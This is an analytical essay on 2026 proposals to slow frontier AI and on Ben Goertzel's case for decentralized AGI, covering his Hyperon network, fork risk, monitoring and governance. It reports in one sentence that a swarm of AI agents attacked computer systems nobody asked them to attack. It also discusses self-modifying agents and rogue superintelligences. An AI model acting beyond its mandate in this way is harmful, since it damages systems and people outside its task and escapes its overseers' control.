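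Computing power does seem to be a chokepoint for the models that companies build now. In a paper on two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has an interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, though it could still be right about what its own models need.

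People would still get around a limit on big training runs, even if Hyperon never works. Goertzel notes that spies can steal a model and that engineers can reverse-engineer one or distill it into something smaller. Better training methods also produce the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would allow stronger models over time. FLI's proxy was good enough for a six-month pause because methods would not change much in that time. In a slowdown lasting years, the threshold would have to keep falling.

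### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants an international deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly and share everything about their work except the models' internal numbers, so that outsiders could check it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

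The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month asked for less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was the same as Tegmark's in 2023, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei's essay came out on 12 September. He had two new worries. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which people call recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

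- outside evaluators, with access like that of employees, inside every leading company
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments

Amodei said explicitly that he did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei quickly and Demis Hassabis more cautiously, according to Goertzel's reply of 14 September.

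The governments were much less willing. Donald Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. China called the plan a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely until something went badly wrong. So the heads of the companies acted roughly as FLI had predicted, ready to slow down if the others did, though they gave up very little by endorsing a slower pace. The two governments looked more like the competitors Raymond described.

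In his reply, Goertzel offered a psychological explanation for the mix of sincere worry, self-interest and elitism that he saw in Amodei and his backers. He argued that evolution left people, himself included, torn between looking after themselves and looking after their group, and that they hide the conflict by telling themselves flattering stories about their motives. He concluded that looking for the right hands to put AGI in is a mistake, since anyone can go wrong under enough competitive pressure. His title calls the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive", meaning that it was meant to fail.

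A plan can work even if the people behind it have mixed motives, but those motives are a good reason to want someone else to enforce it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this point about Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

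On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which moves some way toward Karpf's position. It sets out principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to what FLI asked for. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

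The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. The legal version would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Even that is an upper limit on the delay, because staff and older models could keep working on the next model during each wait.

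Enforcing a speed limit of this kind also depends on people inside the company. Inspectors can look for a giant training run from outside by tracking chips and electricity, but that won't show them whether a company's researchers are using a model finished last week. Goertzel's chokepoint argument applies here in a different form, because the evaluators can watch only the companies that let them in.

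China is the hardest case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose, including one on chip security. But keeping chips from China makes it harder to persuade China to open its data centers to inspectors, and Beijing's talk of the Cold War is unsurprising.

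People are working on the inspections anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and methods that need both, then sketches how the two countries might combine them. Its scenario starts after a "warning shot", an accident alarming enough to change both governments' minds.

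## Is decentralized AGI safer than AGI under central control?

Goertzel's alternative to a pause was for open projects to reach AGI before the big companies did. In 2023 he argued that programmers can build some compassion into a machine's design, but people have to teach it most human values by working alongside early systems on things like education, medicine, science and art. He expected big companies to capture the technology for their shareholders instead. In 2026 he added that a state's ultimate goal is its own dominance. He also wanted an AGI's values to keep developing along with people's, since few people today would want a machine fixed to the values of 1500, or even 1975.

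Goertzel modeled his idea of decentralized AGI on the internet and Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies maintain. Companies and states have a lot of influence over both, but so do many other people. He also wanted AGI to be governed democratically, though probably not through the kind of democracy used to elect governments, which he considers slow and prone to deadlock. He mentioned liquid democracy, in which people can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust. He admitted that decentralization is "not intrinsically beneficial" and that the blockchain world had already shown plenty of chaos, destruction and foolishness.

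Linux is an awkward model for AGI. Much of its appeal is that anyone may copy it, change it and run the result, but a modified copy of an AGI could be a disaster. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt accepted that probably no method could guarantee a friendly AGI, and looked for ways to improve the odds. Goertzel's 2023 essay doesn't deal with copying. He addressed it in 2026, after his team had worked out more of the network he wanted to build.

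### How the parts fit together

Hyperon would handle the reasoning, with its knowledge graph, the Atomspace, split across many machines. SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers can publish AI services and earn tokens, a digital currency, each time someone uses them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes this arrangement along with NuNet, a companion system that finds computing power for the AI programs. NuNet could draw on spare capacity in home computers and phones, and on server farms once used to mine cryptocurrency.

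ASI:Chain, a blockchain, would connect the machines. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together so that none can alter it alone. It can also run programs called smart contracts, which the computers carry out and check jointly. Programmers write both Hyperon's reasoning and ASI:Chain's contracts in the same language, MeTTa, so the network can treat a step of reasoning as a contract. Most of the reasoning would still happen off the blockchain, where it is faster and cheaper.

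### Seven conditions for safety

In 2026 Goertzel set the standard that AGI must never destroy humanity or do it terrible harm, which is less demanding than making it share every human value. He argued that whether open or closed development is more likely to meet that standard depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges".

| Condition | The question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
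|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centers that governments can watch? | No, ordinary computers will do |
| Observability | Can people see what a near-AGI is doing, including whether it is rewriting itself? | Yes, they can read its chains of logic |
| Takeoff | Does self-improvement go gradually or in a sudden leap? | Nobody knows, but people could follow the changes |
| Forkability | Can someone run a copy alone, for their own ends? | Yes, but the copy loses most of its power |
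| Lead-scaling | Does a big network keep pulling ahead of a small breakaway group? | Yes, more participants improve it faster |
| Offense–defense | Does an early lead in AI help attackers or defenders more? | It can help defenders, but not against every weapon |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? | A mix of participants comes closer than a company or a state |

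Some of these answers undermine others. If AGI runs on ordinary computers, any government has enough hardware to run its own. Observability is also uncertain. People can read a chain of logic in Hyperon, but Goertzel wants to use LLMs or similar networks as components, and those would be as hard to read as they are now. People would also have little time to study the changes. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months.

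### Copying the code but not the network

Goertzel's argument depends most on how easily a system can be forked, meaning copied and run independently. Anyone who downloads an ordinary open model can train away its safety behavior and run the result, which Goertzel regards as decentralization done badly. In his network, much of the intelligence would come from the live network itself: a model of the world that everyone keeps updating, a marketplace of cooperating AI agents, and records of which participants have earned trust. A thief could copy the code and a snapshot of the knowledge but not the live network, so the copy would fall behind as the network improved. Goertzel calls this protection a "soft moat".

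In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a way to protect what a decentralized AI network has learned about how to think. At every step, a logic-based AI has to choose among a huge number of possible inferences. It learns to choose well by reasoning slowly at first, keeping the patterns that worked and combining patterns from different fields, such as biology and finance. Goertzel considers this the hardest part of making logic-based AI work at scale, so he wants to split the learned skill into encrypted pieces across many computers. The computers would use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. They would reveal only the next step, and no machine would hold the whole skill in readable form.

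The aim can be put as an inequality. Let Cap be the capability of the live network, Fork the most that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could extract, and θ the level at which a detached system could cause a catastrophe. Goertzel wants

Fork < θ < Cap

so that the network as a whole is above the danger level and everything an attacker could steal is below it. A growing lead does not ensure this. If the network becomes a hundred times more capable and the best stolen copy ten times more capable, the lead has grown, but the copy may have passed θ. The lead helps only if the network uses it to raise θ, for example by developing vaccines before anyone needs them.

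Goertzel lists several ways around the encryption. An attacker could corrupt enough participants, invent fake ones, or collect enough of the network's answers to train an imitation. A single carelessly written log file could expose the hidden skill. The protection would also be weakest early on, while the network is still building up what it needs. And a group with legitimate access could ask for something terrible.

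Goertzel would therefore add monitoring, limits on how often people can query the system, and approval by a broad group of participants for the most dangerous tasks. This makes his network closer to the Future of Life Institute's proposals than it first seems, because it would also have gatekeepers. Hiding the skill from thieves also hides it from the public. Goertzel proposes cryptographic proofs and human review to help address this, but they are less transparent than reasoning that anyone can read.

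In the first part of the essay, Goertzel admits three larger weaknesses. Terrorists with a copy that has a tenth of the network's general intelligence might be able to design a bioweapon, release it and wait in a bunker for a month. A determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. And if votes depend on tokens, the largest holders could take over the governance. He would also give weight to reputation and set constitutional limits on what participants can decide, but he says he and his colleagues have no proven solution yet. He replies to the bioweapon problem that secrecy gives no robust protection either, since secrets leak. That's fair, but an open network offers much of the system to everyone, while a leak gives it only to some people.

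### Who keeps the others in check?

In their 2026 debate, Shapira told Goertzel that he liked the idea of decentralized development but couldn't see how a world full of superhuman AIs would stay in balance. He said that computers can all get faster without hurting one another, but agents that get better at achieving goals share one "game board", where one agent's success can rule out another's. He asked whether one of these "islands" of superhuman intelligence was likely to go rogue, leaving the others to stop it.

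Goertzel called the picture of superintelligences competing on a game board childish. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this wasn't what his life was about, and he doubted that superintelligences would care about such contests either. He expected them to cooperate, because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that hide things from each other. They could also exchange parts of their minds directly, which people can't do.

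This doesn't answer Shapira. Cooperation can be better for the group while one member still gains by cheating, and Goertzel worries about rival AGIs rewriting themselves faster and faster to stay ahead of each other. He also conceded that a group of AIs could be malevolent together. His case therefore depends on the first AGIs being compassionate and staying that way, and his mathematical argument about lasting values doesn't cover those first AGIs.

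Goertzel's argument is stronger for the years before superintelligence, which he considers the most dangerous because people will try to use early AGIs for their own ends. He asked whether it would be worse for groups in every country to do this or for Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin to each control an AGI. He thought a benevolent world government was a pleasant idea for science fiction. But he left out other options, such as having a handful of companies develop AGI under outside audit, which is roughly what FLI wanted in 2023.

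Two proposals in FLI's letter, legal liability and the tracing of leaked models, would be difficult to apply to Goertzel's network. If nobody owns an AGI, a court would have trouble deciding whom to hold liable, and if anyone may copy its code, tracing a leak achieves little. Yoshua Bengio's 2023 post doesn't clearly favor either side, since his fear of malicious users is a reason to limit access but his worry about losing open science is a reason not to.

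### An illustration with five holders and a thousand

The numbers here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each holder of a powerful AGI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the holders are independent. If p is that chance and n is the number of holders, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This comes to 0.5 percent with five holders and 63 percent with a thousand, even though each holder is equally careful. Five holders would reach 63 percent only if each had about an 18 percent chance.

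Goertzel has to change at least one assumption to conclude that decentralization is safer. He could argue that a few powerful holders in an arms race are far more dangerous than ordinary participants, but each holder would have to be about 180 times as dangerous just to match the combined risk from the thousand participants. That would mean a yearly risk of 18 percent per holder, which is hard to reconcile with the π percent chance of doom he gave Shapira, even as a joke.

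The soft moat is a better reply. If a detached copy is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a thousand participants don't amount to a thousand holders, and the question becomes who governs the network. Goertzel could also rely on the participants to stop one another, in which case they aren't independent. To bring the risk from a thousand holders back down to 0.5 percent, they would have to stop 99.5 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That might be possible with computer attacks, which people can often detect and repair. It is much less likely with an engineered virus, as Goertzel admits, because nobody can take it back after its release.

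### Would it help to speed everyone up?

Goertzel wanted Shapira's hypothetical dial to control more than the speed of AI research, because so much depends on who develops the AI and how. He then chose to speed up research for everyone because he expected to reach AGI first anyway.

Speeding up or slowing down every team equally wouldn't change which one builds AGI first. If Goertzel's team is going to win, it could win later and have more time to work out the governance he says it still needs. The better reason for speed is that AGI could cure diseases sooner and help avert other disasters. If his team isn't going to win, speeding up brings forward the corporate and military AGI he fears.

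There is little evidence that Goertzel's team is ahead. Around 2007 he gave talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and he now says humanity didn't try. His team's most promising recent system is OmegaClaw, an agent that combines an LLM with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to someone. It sometimes misunderstood what people wanted, and it occasionally broke itself by changing its code, so the team had it test changes on a clone first. Goertzel was impressed that it could do much more than he thought he had built into it, but he said the improvement doesn't necessarily show up on benchmarks. The system still gets much of its ability from standard LLMs.

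### What exists, and who owns it

According to the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, SingularityNET and its partners in the alliance released the first developer versions of Hyperon and ASI:Chain on 13 November 2025. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that ASI:Chain had reached a public test phase by the second quarter of 2026, with the full launch due late in the year. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026), an article that appears to be machine-written, still described ASI:Chain as being at the earlier developer stage at the end of July. Goertzel told Shapira that the infrastructure for running Hyperon at scale "basically works" and that his team was now rebuilding two decades of AGI prototypes on it.

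There seems to be no published independent test of either system. Dey and Viradecha tested a different part of the alliance's technology, Agentverse, a platform where people run and find AI agents. Of about 204 functions in its documentation, 29 worked fully with a standard access key and another 15 needed extra authentication or settings. Dey and Viradecha also counted 62 missing capabilities, including some in security, memory and monitoring. Operators couldn't search an agent's logs, and the platform kept only recent ones. They still consider Agentverse one of the most complete platforms of its kind, and their results don't show that Hyperon will fail. But the immune system Goertzel describes would need much better records than Agentverse provided.

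Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, reviewed the leading projects that combine AI with tokens and asked whether their decentralization is an illusion. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes the review as finding that the tokens are used mainly for speculation and that most of the computing happens off the blockchain. The second finding weakens Goertzel's argument less than it might seem to, because he plans to do most of Hyperon's reasoning off the blockchain anyway. His argument depends more on whether many different people own the machines.

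The alliance has already had one serious quarrel over tokens. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed it in 2024 and agreed to merge their tokens. Ocean left in October 2025, saying it needed to control its own token, as The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports. The remaining members are Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, which provides computing power.

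Unchained reports an analysis suggesting that Ocean converted its own tokens into about 286 million alliance tokens, then sent nearly 270 million of them, worth $120 million, to an exchange or a private trading firm. The head of Fetch.ai accused Ocean of unauthorized transfers. According to Hayes, Ocean said that the disputed treasury belonged to an independent body. Whoever was right, the dispute involved a very large block of tokens, so Goertzel's worry about big holders is a practical one. Hayes also reports that 91 operators help run the network, with about 557 million tokens pledged as security, but those totals don't show how much the largest holders control.

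Goertzel has a financial interest in the outcome. In November 2025 Robotics and Automation News described him as chief executive of both SingularityNET and the alliance. The alliance's token had a market value of $541 million on the day of the Shapira debate. SingularityNET pays developers from tokens it set aside at its first public sale, and Goertzel expects future AGI services to create heavy demand for the token because the system would convert customers' dollar payments into it. It is unclear how many tokens he owns.

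Goertzel is also raising money for a new organization, OpenBGI, with a foundation to protect its mission and a commercial company to sell its technology. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he writes that nobody should trust a single party with the first AGI, including "my own sweet self". He blames OpenAI's turn toward profit on its nonprofit's lack of money and power, and wants OpenBGI's foundation to have permanent control over the mission and the open-source research code. That may protect the project from its investors, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the foundation.
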